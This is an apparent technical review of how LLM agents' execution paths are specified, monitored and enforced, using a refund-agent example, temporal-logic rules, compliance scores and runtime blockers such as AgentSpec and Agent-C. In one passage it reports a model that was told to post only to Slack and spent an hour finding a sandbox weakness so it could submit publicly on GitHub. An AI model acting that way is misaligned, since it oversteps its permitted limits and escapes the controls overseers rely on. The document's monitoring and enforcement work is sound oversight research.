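# Defining and monitoring the execution paths of LLM agents in production

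## Execution paths and the ways they can go wrong

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, until it stops and reports back. Companies use agents to change flight bookings, repair software and settle customer complaints, and many of the actions involved alter records or move money. Anyone running an agent in production, meaning in live use with real customers, has to care about those actions as well as the final answer, because two runs can give the same answer even if only one reached it acceptably.

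The model acts on the outside world through surrounding software called the harness, which many papers call a "scaffold" or "framework". The harness supplies instructions and tools, executes the model's requests and returns the results. A tool call is one request to run a function or command with its arguments, such as looking up order 4417. The execution path is the ordered sequence of actions the agent takes in one run, whether or not anyone records it. The trace is the record of that run, with actions, arguments, results and sometimes the model's reasoning.

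*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents one recorded step as $c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$, where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ the arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position in the run. A trace is the list $\langle c_0, c_1, \dots, c_{n-1} \rangle$. The position matters because many rules about agents concern which steps must come before others.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also treats the model and harness as one unit, because a test of "the agent" always exercises both. It warns that behaviour varies between runs, so the same request can take different paths.

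### One refund, three paths

Take an online shop whose refund agent has five tools. `authenticate` confirms who the customer is, `get_order` fetches the order, `check_eligibility` tests the order against the refund policy, `refund` sends the money and `notify` tells the customer. The shop has two rules about sequence: the agent must authenticate the customer before it opens an order, and it must check eligibility before it pays. Three customers write in, and the agent makes these calls:

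- **Run A:** `authenticate`, `get_order`, `check_eligibility`, `refund`, `notify`
- **Run B:** `get_order`, `authenticate`, `check_eligibility`, `refund`, `notify`
- **Run C:** `authenticate`, `get_order`, `refund`, `notify`

The customer in run C is eligible, so all three runs end with the same correct refund, and a test that checks only the payment would pass them all. But in run B the agent opened an order before it knew who was asking, so it would also have opened the order for a stranger who guessed the order number. In run C it paid without checking whether the customer was eligible. Elkoussy and Perez, who show a similar pair of runs with the same answer but different traces, argue that in such settings following the procedure is part of correctness. A clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications has made an error even if its recommendation turns out to be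 sound.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk very similar to this example. A script produces runs that are correct by construction, and a second program inserts a single fault into a copy of each. The refund tool pays even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payments interface would, and only a separate rule checker detects the omission. Skipping the check doesn't change the amount of a full-price refund, but it leads to an overpayment when the policy deducts a restocking fee. The agent in run C got the right result only because of the customer it happened to have.

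Mohammadi then gave a language model only the customer's request and the final reply, and asked it to spot the faulty runs. For four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often because the text it received was identical. A better model would not help, because the request and reply don't contain the information needed to detect these faults. However, the experiment does not establish that agents often skip the check. When Mohammadi let a language model control the agent for 60 episodes, the checks flagged 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early.

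The available figures on how often good results hide bad procedure come from benchmarks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reexamined runs on τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service that grades an agent largely by the final state of the database. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes involved at least one breach of procedure. A language model identified the breaches, and the researchers confirmed about 94% of its verdicts when they checked all 131 airline cases by hand. The range is wide partly because the category is broad, covering misquoted prices, misstated policies and unanswered questions. Actions that broke the policy made up between 24% and 35% of the errors in the airline cases, depending on the model. The share of successes with a fault like run C's is therefore well below the overall 27% to 78%, though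 far from negligible.

The three models in that study date from 2025. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, most of them newer, on 555 simulated customer-management tasks. Each task had its own checks on the agent's actions, their arguments and order, the reply, and the final records. For the four systems graded both with these checks and on the reply alone, reply-only grading overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

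Checking only the sequence of actions can also miss errors. In one reported run, the reply, the actions and their order all passed, but the agent had carried out a $15.50 checkout twice. The error showed up in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

### Violation, failure and anomaly

A run can go wrong or be unusual in three ways. A **violation** is a path that breaks a rule in the specification, the explicit statement of which paths are required, allowed or forbidden. A **failure** is a run that does not achieve its task. An **anomaly** is a path that is rare among recorded runs. These often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

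Run C can be a violation without being a failure or an anomaly. Suppose an edit to the agent's instructions last month caused it to skip the eligibility check for most customers. The run breaks the rule by skipping the check, but the refund is correct and the path is now the most common one in the shop's records.

An agent can violate its instructions and still produce a good result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. The model found a real improvement in a public contest for training a small language model quickly. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a public submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could make one. Other contestants went on to use the improvement,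 so the run was a success if judged by its research result.

An ordinary outage can cause a pure failure. The agent authenticates the customer, fetches the order, checks eligibility and calls `refund`, but the payment service is down and returns an error. The agent then calls `notify` to explain the delay. It has kept both rules and made its tool calls in the same order as in run A, but the customer has not received the refund.

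In many of the failures that Banerjee and colleagues report, the agent did nothing forbidden. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents broke none of them in 2,408 of 2,640 trials but met every requirement in only 1,764, so in 644 trials the agent respected the prohibitions and still fell short. Some of these may count as violations in the wider sense, because the requirements include steps the agent had to take and their order. Respecting every prohibition does not show that an agent did its task well, since an agent that does nothing also respects them all.

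A pure anomaly could occur when a customer has bought the same kettle four times and forgotten the order number. The agent authenticates her, calls `get_order` repeatedly until it finds the right purchase, and then proceeds as in run A. Such a trace is rare in the shop's records, but nothing in it needs correcting.

In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, an agent asked for a ride to a McDonald's made 25 tool calls, 18 more than necessary. They included five searches based on wrong guesses about a destination the customer had already given. The booking succeeded. Whether the path counts as an anomaly depends on the agent's other runs. If the model routinely guesses like this, 25 calls is its usual path, and the waste is a cost problem that a search for rare runs will not find.

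The literature does not consistently distinguish between anomalies, silent failures and drift. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) defines anomaly detection as the task of finding silent failures, and it lists drift, in which an agent diverges from the intended path, as one such failure. *TraceAegis* (2025), a security system that works from records of tool calls, classifies each execution path as normal or abnormal and equates normal with benign. This leaves no category for paths that are unusual but harmless, or common but harmful. Detection rates in this field are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three the researchers counted.

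### What each one takes to establish

Finding a violation requires a specification. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check policy compliance where no explicit policy exists, and that it misses experts' unwritten norms even where one does. The wording of the specification also determines which violations are caught. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund agent that combines a check of the final records with a list of required tool calls. Suppose the shop wrote such a list for its five tools and checked only that each call occurred. Run C would fail because `check_eligibility` is missing, but Run B would pass because it includes all five calls and the list does not specify their order.

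A specification can also be too strict. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check traces against them. In one simulated airline run, a customer asked the agent to find clashing reservations and cancel the duplicates. The agent did so and got a perfect score from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. AgentPex found four stylistic lapses, such as a subjective comment on the customer's itinerary, and four messages that broke an explicit rule by combining text with a tool call. It also marked the agent down for not fetching the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

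That last complaint is the one most people would care about, because a cancellation can fail without an error. But the missing step came from a plan AgentPex predicted for the task, and a predicted plan has less authority than the airline's written rules. It is hard to act on a count of "violations" that combines departures from predicted plans, breaches of written rules, and matters of tone.

Calling a run a failure requires an outcome label, which is a judgement from a reliable source on whether the run achieved its task. Benchmarks come with labels because their designers know the correct final state, but labels are scarce in production. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) concentrates on silent failures, in which the agent leaves the task undone, raises no error and ends with a fluent message. Most failures in the paper's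 benchmark runs were silent, with the agent stopping or handing the customer to a human, but a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off.

For the refund agent, the label arrives after the run. It might come from the payment ledger a few days later, or from a customer who writes in again. Labels can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it used a loophole in the airline's policy to find the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen.

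Anomalies are defined relative to a set of past runs, and someone has to choose which runs go into it. Naagarajan and Streif use only successful runs, which a company could identify from later events, and set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of good runs trigger it. This excludes failures from the reference set but can still let in violations. Run C ended in a correct refund, so it is included along with run A. If a shop's agent habitually skips the check, skipping it will therefore count as normal.

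Rarity is also weak evidence of failure, partly because an agent that gives up early looks much like one that has finished. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that scores how unusual a run's pattern of actions is compared with the trusted runs. It scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test used 660 benchmark runs, only 64 of them successful, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

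### The order of the work

These differences in evidence suggest an order for building an agent's monitoring. The first step is to state the rules, because this needs no data and every later claim about a violation refers to them. Enforcement can begin immediately afterward. For example, the harness can refuse the `refund` call in run C on the agent's first day, before the shop has collected any traces. Recording should also start that day, in a form that makes runs comparable, because unrecorded paths can't be recovered.

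With enough traces, the shop can find its agent's usual paths and pick out the rare ones, even without labels. It does need labels to look for features of a path that predict failure, so that has to wait until it has some from the ledger and the complaints desk. Reviewing whole traces takes the most reading per run, but it lets the shop look for problems that no rule covers, including the sequences OpenAI describes in which each step looks acceptable on its own.

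## Writing rules for the order of an agent's actions

The refund shop has two rules about the order of the agent's actions, and it needs to write them so that someone can check a run against them. The easiest option is to put a sentence in the agent's instructions. The shop could also write out one correct path and compare every run with it, or build the order into the software as a fixed workflow. Or it could write each rule separately in a formal language and leave the rest of the path to the agent. The choice determines how much freedom the agent keeps and whether a program can decide if a run complied.

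### Instructions in the prompt

The shop would probably begin with the prompt, the text that the harness gives the model before it starts work. The shop might add "Always check eligibility before you issue a refund." Its managers can state any rule in prose, including exceptions and reasons, and a capable model can apply the rule to cases they never listed.

A rule written in prose has no built-in test for compliance. The sentence leaves open whether the agent must check each item in an order or check the order once, and whether yesterday's check still counts today. A person or a second model has to read the trace and interpret the sentence to decide whether a run complied, and two readers may disagree.

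Interviews with 20 teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggest that prompts also grow over time, as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies. The paper's survey covered 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Of the 33 who gave the length of their prompt, about half kept it under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but four went above 10,000.

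Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Plug in the Safety Chip* that language models cope badly with this growth, because complex constraints are harder to keep and can distract the model from its task. They gave a simulated household robot 20 tasks with five constraints each, such as closing the fridge after opening it. One version of the agent had the constraints in its prompt. In another, a program checked each proposed action against a formal version of the constraints, and they report that this agent kept to them strictly. Current models follow long instructions better than those of 2024, so the difference between the two versions may have changed. The shop still needs the sentence in the prompt, because the model has to know the rule to follow it, but it needs something else to check whether the model followed it.

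### A reference path

A second approach takes run A as the correct path and measures how far each new run departs from it. The usual measure is edit distance, which counts each inserted, deleted or replaced call as 1. Run C lacks `check_eligibility` but otherwise matches run A, so its distance is 1. Run B swaps the first two calls, and repairing a swap takes two edits, so its distance is 2. Edit distance therefore ranks run C above run B, even though run C paid without checking eligibility.

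The run for the customer who had bought the same kettle four times scores even worse. If the agent needs four `get_order` calls to find the right purchase, the run is at distance 3 even though it is harmless.

A finer scale of penalties doesn't solve the problem. Elkoussy and Perez use a version in which calling the right tool with the wrong arguments adds a penalty of only 0.5, but the penalty still depends on the type of edit and ignores which call the agent left out. The shop could set the penalty for a missing `check_eligibility` to 10, but it would then have written a rule about that call, and comparing the run with the reference path would add little.

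*Beyond the Final Answer* criticises benchmarks that rely on a single reference path because they penalise valid alternatives and scale poorly. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) lists the alternatives. Its designers identify by hand which tools depend on which others, and an algorithm generates every path that respects those dependencies. During the test, each matching call the agent makes eliminates some of the remaining paths, and a call that matches none of them ends the attempt. One task, turning a ranking of popular films into a presentation, uses four tools and has five acceptable paths.

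That works when the useful calls are few and known in advance. A refund agent may look up orders any number of times, so no finite list can cover all its acceptable paths.

### A fixed workflow

A state machine describes a process as a set of states, the permitted moves between them, a starting state and a final one. The shop could give each tool its own state and allow the move to `refund` only from `check_eligibility`. If the harness follows the machine, run C cannot happen.

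*Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) shows how a developer can write such a machine as a short formula. Its example is ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The formula requires a question, then a repeating cycle of thought, action, action input and observation until a final thought appears, and then an answer. A program checks the model's output against the machine and corrects any departures. Each state is a kind of text, so the machine fixes the order of the steps but leaves the choice of tools to the model. Crouse and colleagues wanted the model to have that freedom, and criticized agents with a hard-coded path for removing it.

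A full workflow is burdensome to write because it must include every permitted move. It needs an extra branch for a customer who asks about delivery halfway through a refund, and another for a payment service that goes down. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents a five-state machine for a demonstration in which a weather agent hands greetings and farewells to two helper agents. It then argues that a complete machine often specifies too much, and replaces it with three partial rules. One rule requires that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call is the greeting and the call after that returns control.

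All ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied the rules. When a small Llama model ran the two helpers, some of the ten runs broke the rules. The demonstration is too small to estimate how often agents make errors. Its rules are also still strict, since a harmless lookup between the transfer and the greeting would count as an error.

### How tightly companies constrain their agents

Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows, in which the sequence of tasks was defined in advance. An LLM agent for insurance, for instance, always looked up the coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, but it could choose how to do each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests on the output.

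In the survey, 68% of the 60 deployed agents with data on this point ran for no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Teams restricted customer-facing agents most, using fixed action sequences, preset document stores and human approval at critical steps. Six of the interviewed teams allowed their agents only to read data. Such agents need fewer rules about the order of their actions because they cannot take actions that require earlier checks, such as moving money.

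Among 31 respondents, 42% used rule-based methods to check the work, fewer than the 74% who used human review or the 52% who used a language model as judge.

Pan and colleagues collected these answers between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, from teams using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Companies may have loosened their workflows since then as models improved. When a team does this, the workflow no longer guarantees the order of the agent's actions, so the team has to state separately which parts of that order still matter.

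### Rules over time

Each declarative rule puts a single condition on the agent's path and leaves everything else open. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, gives these rules an exact meaning.

Number the calls in a run from 0, and treat the name of each tool as a statement that is true at the positions where the agent calls that tool. In run A, `refund` is true at position 3 and false everywhere else. The usual logical symbols apply: ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The temporal operators look forward from a given position:

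- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always") is true if $\varphi$ is true at this position and every later one.
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") is true if $\varphi$ is true at this position or some later one.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ is true at this position or some later one, and $\varphi$ is true at every position before that.
- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") is true if there is a next position and $\varphi$ is true there.

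Pnueli's logic describes programs that may run forever. For agents, researchers use a version for finite traces, which end at the last call. In this version, $\mathsf{F}\,\text{notify}$ is false if the run ends without a call to `notify`. Nobody can declare it false earlier, because the agent may still make that call.

The shop's first rule is that the agent must not open an order before it authenticates the customer. A natural attempt is $\neg\text{get\_order}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{authenticate}$. Run B fails, because it calls `get_order` at position 0 and `authenticate` only at position 1. But "until" also requires that `authenticate` occurs at some point, so a run in which a customer only asks about opening hours would fail too. The weak until, $\mathsf{W}$, removes that demand: $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ is true if $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true or if $\varphi$ simply stays true to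 the end. With two further rules, that the agent must notify the customer after a refund and must pay at most once, the specification becomes:

$$\neg\text{get\_order}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{authenticate}$$

$$\neg\text{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{check\_eligibility}$$

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{notify})$$

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{refund})$$

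Run A satisfies all four rules. Run B breaks only the authentication rule. Run C breaks only the eligibility rule, because it calls `refund` at position 2 and never calls `check_eligibility`. The kettle customer's run passes, since no rule limits how often the agent may call `get_order`.

DECLARE, a language for business processes that Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst presented in 2007, provides named templates for logical formulas, so managers don't have to write the formulas themselves. "Precedence" means that one activity may happen only after another has happened, which covers the rules about authentication and eligibility. "Response" means that one activity must eventually follow another, such as a notification after a refund. An analyst picks a template and fills in the two activities. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as a direct motivation for their own language.

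Rules that refer only to tool names don't cover the tools' arguments or results. The agent could check order 4417 and then refund order 4418, or receive the verdict "not eligible" and issue the refund anyway, and both runs would satisfy the eligibility rule. A single check also satisfies the rule for the rest of the conversation, however many refunds follow.

### Rules about particular orders

Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, closes this gap by letting rules refer to each call's arguments and results as well as its name. `CalledWith` is true if the agent called a tool with the specified arguments, and `CalledWithResult` also requires a specified result. Other built-in conditions cover counts and order, and developers can add functions for anything else. Elkoussy and Perez use the same rules to score finished runs, block calls and train models.

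The language also has quantifiers, which apply a rule to every member of a set drawn from the trace. Let $\text{Refunded}(\tau)$ be the set of order numbers that received a refund in trace $\tau$. The shop can then require:

$$\forall x \in \text{Refunded}(\tau).\ \text{CalledWithResult}(\text{check\_eligibility},\ \text{eligible},\ \{\text{order}: x\})$$

The program lists the refunded orders, substitutes each one for $x$ and tests the result. A refund of order 4418 now needs a positive check of order 4418. This formula does not require the check to come first, so the shop would pair it with a rule that the check must precede the refund. The shop should also limit refunds to one per order rather than one per conversation, because a customer may return two purchases in the same conversation.

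Two of AgentLTL's definitions can lead a developer to write a faulty rule. The `Before` condition is false if either call is missing, so using it to require `check_eligibility` before `refund` would fail an agent that correctly refuses an ineligible customer. The built-in conditions apply to the whole trace, so `Called(refund)` has the same truth value at every position. If the shop wrote its notification rule with `Called`, a run that told the customer about the refund before paying it would pass. The rule needs a custom function, which receives the position.

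Even with data, each formula applies to one trace at a time. The shop could not use one to require that two customers with identical orders receive the same treatment, because checking that would mean comparing two runs.

For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers, each with its own weight. The last column gives examples from the refund shop.

| Layer | What a rule requires | Weight | Example |
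|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The prescribed branch, and no call from the forbidden one | 2.0 | No `refund` after "not eligible" |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Values the request already contains | 1.5 | `get_order` uses the customer's order number |
| 3. Full sequence | All reference calls in order, with extra calls allowed between them | 4.0 | The five calls of run A |
| 4. Pair order | One particular call before another | 3.0 | `check_eligibility` before `refund` |
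| 5. Counts | An exact number of calls | 3.0 | One `refund` |
| 6. Exact arguments | All values, including computed ones | 1.0 | The price minus the restocking fee |

The layers make it possible to tell different kinds of mistakes apart. One miscalculated number early in a run can break every later rule that depends on it, but the last layer has a low weight, so this doesn't bring the score of an otherwise orderly run close to zero. Layers 3 to 5, which concern order and counts, carry about 73% of the total weight.

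### Turning rules into a score

The compliance score is the weighted share of the rules that a trace satisfies:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 3 to authenticating before `get_order`, 4 to checking eligibility before `refund`, 2 to paying at most once and 1 to notifying after a refund, for a total of 10. Run A breaks no rules and scores 1. Run B breaks the authentication rule and scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Run C breaks the eligibility rule and scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Edit distance ranked runs B and C in the opposite order.

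But the new order depends on the weights. With equal weights, both runs would score 0.75, and if the shop cared more about privacy than about wrong payments, it could swap the 3 and the 4 and put run B last. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights do not come from the logic and that they strongly affect the score.

The weights also set trade-offs between rules that the shop may not have intended. Here, opening an order too early lowers the score as much as paying twice and never notifying the customer combined (2 + 1). Adding rules changes the score too. If the shop adds ten politeness rules with a weight of 1 each, and run C keeps them all, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although the agent has still paid without checking. When breaking a rule is serious on its own, the shop should count the breaches instead of averaging them into the score. The score is more useful for comparing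 versions of an agent under the same set of rules.

An agent can also score high and still fail the task, since even an agent that makes no calls scores 1. In the AgentLTL benchmark, which has twelve types of procedure built from simple arithmetic tools, Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance score of 0.87 but got the right answer in only 43% of runs.

### Checking where an answer came from

A specification can also restrict what the agent tells the customer. Elkoussy and Perez include a grounding rule, which requires every entity in the final answer to appear in a tool result:

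$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a),\ e \in \text{out}(\tau)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $\text{ent}(a)$ is the set of names, file paths and numbers in it, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ is the set of them in the tool results. If the refund agent writes that $48 is on its way, the rule requires that some tool returned $48. The rule would catch an invented amount, but it would also flag a correct amount that the agent calculated itself by subtracting the restocking fee.

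To test the rule, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models ten questions about each of 16 public Python repositories, all of the form "which file defines this function or class?" The models could list directories and read files. They answered each question twice under an ordinary prompt and twice under a strict one, which told them to use only what they had read or to say that they didn't know. This produced 1,917 valid traces. Only the contents of files the model had opened counted as evidence.

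For every model and prompt, at most 4.1% of answers were both correct and grounded. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers satisfied the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were recalling well-known code from training. That is plausible, but the rule would produce the same result if a model inferred the right file from a directory listing, or added one unsupported name to an otherwise supported answer. The evidence from repository popularity is also inconclusive, because the paper reports it inconsistently. In the main text, accuracy falls from 52% to 24% as repositories become less popular, as expected if the models were relying on memory, but the appendix assigns 52% to the least popular group and 24% to the most popular.

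The strict prompt made more answers grounded, largely because the models refused to answer. A refusal contains no names to check, so it passes automatically. Refusals made up 92% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B under this prompt and 71% of those from Gemma-4-31B. Many of the wrong answers from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, passed because the model opened the wrong file and then named it.

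The researchers then gave each trace to another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. The judge and the rule both rejected most answers. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but two unrelated checks with the same rejection rates would have agreed on about 75%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.09.

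The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that an answer must pass the rule for the judge to accept it, but that passing isn't enough. Their figures don't fit this conclusion. They imply that the judge and the rule both accepted the answer in only about 2.5% of traces, so more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. The rule takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but this test doesn't show that it detects unsupported answers reliably.

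*GroundEval* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a true answer is invalid if the agent could not have reached it within the task's limits on access, timing and cause. Run B could pass the grounding rule, since everything in its reply could have come from a tool result, but it would fail this standard because the agent took some of that information from an order it was not yet allowed to open.

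### Good paths that nobody foresaw

Any rule about order may exclude a good path that a capable agent could find. The flight-booking test that Anthropic describes was not about the order of calls, but it also failed Opus 4.5 for a good solution that the test's designers had not foreseen. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, since an unexpected path may be correct. It recommends looser checks on the outcome, such as having a language model assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

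Grading only the outcome gives the agent the most freedom, but run C also passes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that τ-bench uses a reference sequence of calls to determine the correct final state and passes any path that leads to an equivalent state.

The objection is strongest against specifications that fix the whole order. If the refund agent makes each of its five calls exactly once, it can order them in 120 ways. A reference path accepts one of these orders, while the shop's four rules accept ten, as well as runs with extra lookups.

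For the AgentLTL benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez used a reference trace for each task to generate rules covering the full sequence of actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence. The model departed from the procedure in its prompts, but this did no damage because the tools only performed arithmetic and changed nothing outside the run. A company would learn little from a low score of this kind about whether the agent was dangerous.

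Looser rules can instead let through bad paths that nobody foresaw. In three of the ten orders that the shop's rules accept, the agent pays the refund before it authenticates the customer. One of these orders is `check_eligibility`, `refund`, `notify`, `authenticate`, `get_order`. The shop may never notice this if its eligibility tool needs details that only `get_order` returns, because the agent then has to authenticate and open the order first. A new version of the tool that accepts a bare order number would remove that protection. The shop can fix the problem by adding the rule $\neg\text{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{authenticate}$, which leaves seven orders.

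The shop can test each rule by asking whether it can name a harm that breaking the rule could cause even when the refund turns out to be correct. Opening an order too early can expose a stranger's purchases, and paying without a check will eventually send money to someone who isn't owed it. Reading the returns policy before or after opening the order harms nobody, so the shop should let the agent choose when to read it.

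Even a rule that passes this test will sometimes flag a good run. Suppose a customer has already logged in on the website, and the agent opens her order without calling `authenticate`. The run breaks the rule but is fine, so the shop should change the rule to accept either a call to `authenticate` or an existing login. Elkoussy and Perez point out that domain experts have to do this work. Their paper does not examine how mistakes in the rules distort the scores.

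Language models can help draft the rules. Yang and colleagues had one translate constraints from English into LTL, then asked a person who knew the logic to verify each formula. They cited evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. The reviewer should also try the formula on a few runs already known to follow or break the rule. For the authentication rule, Run B and a run where the customer only asks about opening hours would together expose most mistakes.

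How strict a rule can reasonably be depends on what happens when a run breaks it. If the shop only scores finished runs, a reviewer loses a few minutes to a false alarm about the logged-in customer. If the harness blocks the call, the same false alarm may keep the customer from getting her refund.

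## Enforcing the rules before an action runs and through training

The harness executes the model's tool calls, so it can also refuse them. In run C, refusing the refund call would have stopped the refund before any money moved, whereas scoring the finished run would have revealed the skipped check only afterwards. The shop can also use the same rules to train the model to propose fewer forbidden calls.

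### Checking the path so far

When the agent proposes a call, the harness adds it to the prefix (the path so far) and checks the resulting sequence against the rules. If the sequence breaks no rule, the harness runs the call and records the result. Otherwise, it can block the call and tell the model why, carry out a different action, ask a person to decide, or end the run.

In run C, the first two calls, `authenticate` and `get_order`, pass. The agent then proposes `refund`. No later call can repair this sequence, because an eligibility check would come after the payment. In run B, the harness can decide at the first call, because the agent proposes `get_order` before authenticating the customer, and no later call can change that.

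Elkoussy and Perez call a rule $\kappa$ enforceable during a run if it has a "bad prefix", meaning a prefix $p$ that breaks the rule however the run continues:

$$\exists p\ \forall e:\ p \cdot e \not\models \kappa$$

Here $e$ is any continuation, $p \cdot e$ is the whole path, and $\not\models \kappa$ means that this path breaks the rule.

The rule that the agent must notify the customer after a refund has no bad prefix, because a later call to `notify` could still satisfy it. AgentLTL therefore checks such rules only when it scores the finished trace.

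The shop could instead require the agent to notify the customer within two calls of the refund. If the first call does something else, the harness can reject any second call that isn't the notification. Or the harness could treat the agent's attempt to finish as a proposed action and check that too. Neither method helps if the agent crashes right after the refund, so the shop also needs a separate job that looks for refunds without a notification.

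The harness decides before the proposed call runs, so it can't use the call's result. For example, it can require that an earlier check returned "eligible", but it can't base its decision on whether the refund will succeed.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test and the response. In their opening example, an agent is about to transfer money, and the rule asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a family member. The shop could write its eligibility rule in the same form:

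```
rule @check_before_refund
trigger refund
check !eligibility_confirmed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The shop would have to supply `eligibility_confirmed`, a Python function that searches the trace for a positive eligibility check on the same order. The language has no temporal operators, so any rule that depends on earlier steps needs a function like this one.

AgentSpec offers four responses. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` asks a person, `invoke_action` runs an action the rule's author chose, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke so it can propose something else. The system connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and can intervene before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent declares it has finished. The shop could enforce its notification rule at that last point, using `invoke_action` to call `notify` if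 the agent tries to finish after an unannounced refund.

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote rules based on the descriptions of those risks. They report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the unsafe executions, but this depends on which cases are counted. Their table shows that the agent tried to run code 422 times and that the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are left out because the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

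In a second test, a simulated household robot received hazardous tasks in ten categories. The rules kept it from completing any of them, whereas without rules it completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. The rules also slightly reduced the robot's success on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, a self-driving system complied with the rules in every run of eight traffic scenarios. Wang and colleagues report that the checks take milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to propose an action.

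OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, also wrote a set of rules. For the robot, 96% of the alarms these rules raised were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. They also caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. A newer model would probably write better rules, but when a rule never triggers, nothing indicates that it is wrong.

### Generating a permitted call instead

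The shop's authentication rule lets a customer authenticate as herself and then ask for somebody else's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a system called Agent-C. Its rule lets an agent open an order only if the agent has successfully looked up the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C gets the owner's identity from the shop's data, through read-only functions that the tool developers supply.

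Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all calls or about some call. The shop's eligibility rule becomes:

$$\forall t\,\big(\text{tool}_t = \text{refund} \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(\text{tool}_{t'} = \text{check\_eligibility} \wedge \text{order}_{t'} = \text{order}_t)\big)$$

In words, every refund at a time $t$ needs an eligibility check of the same order at some earlier time $t'$. Agent-C combines the formulas for all the rules with a list of the calls so far and the proposed call, then passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Here Z3 searches for a complete run that begins with these calls and follows every rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead.

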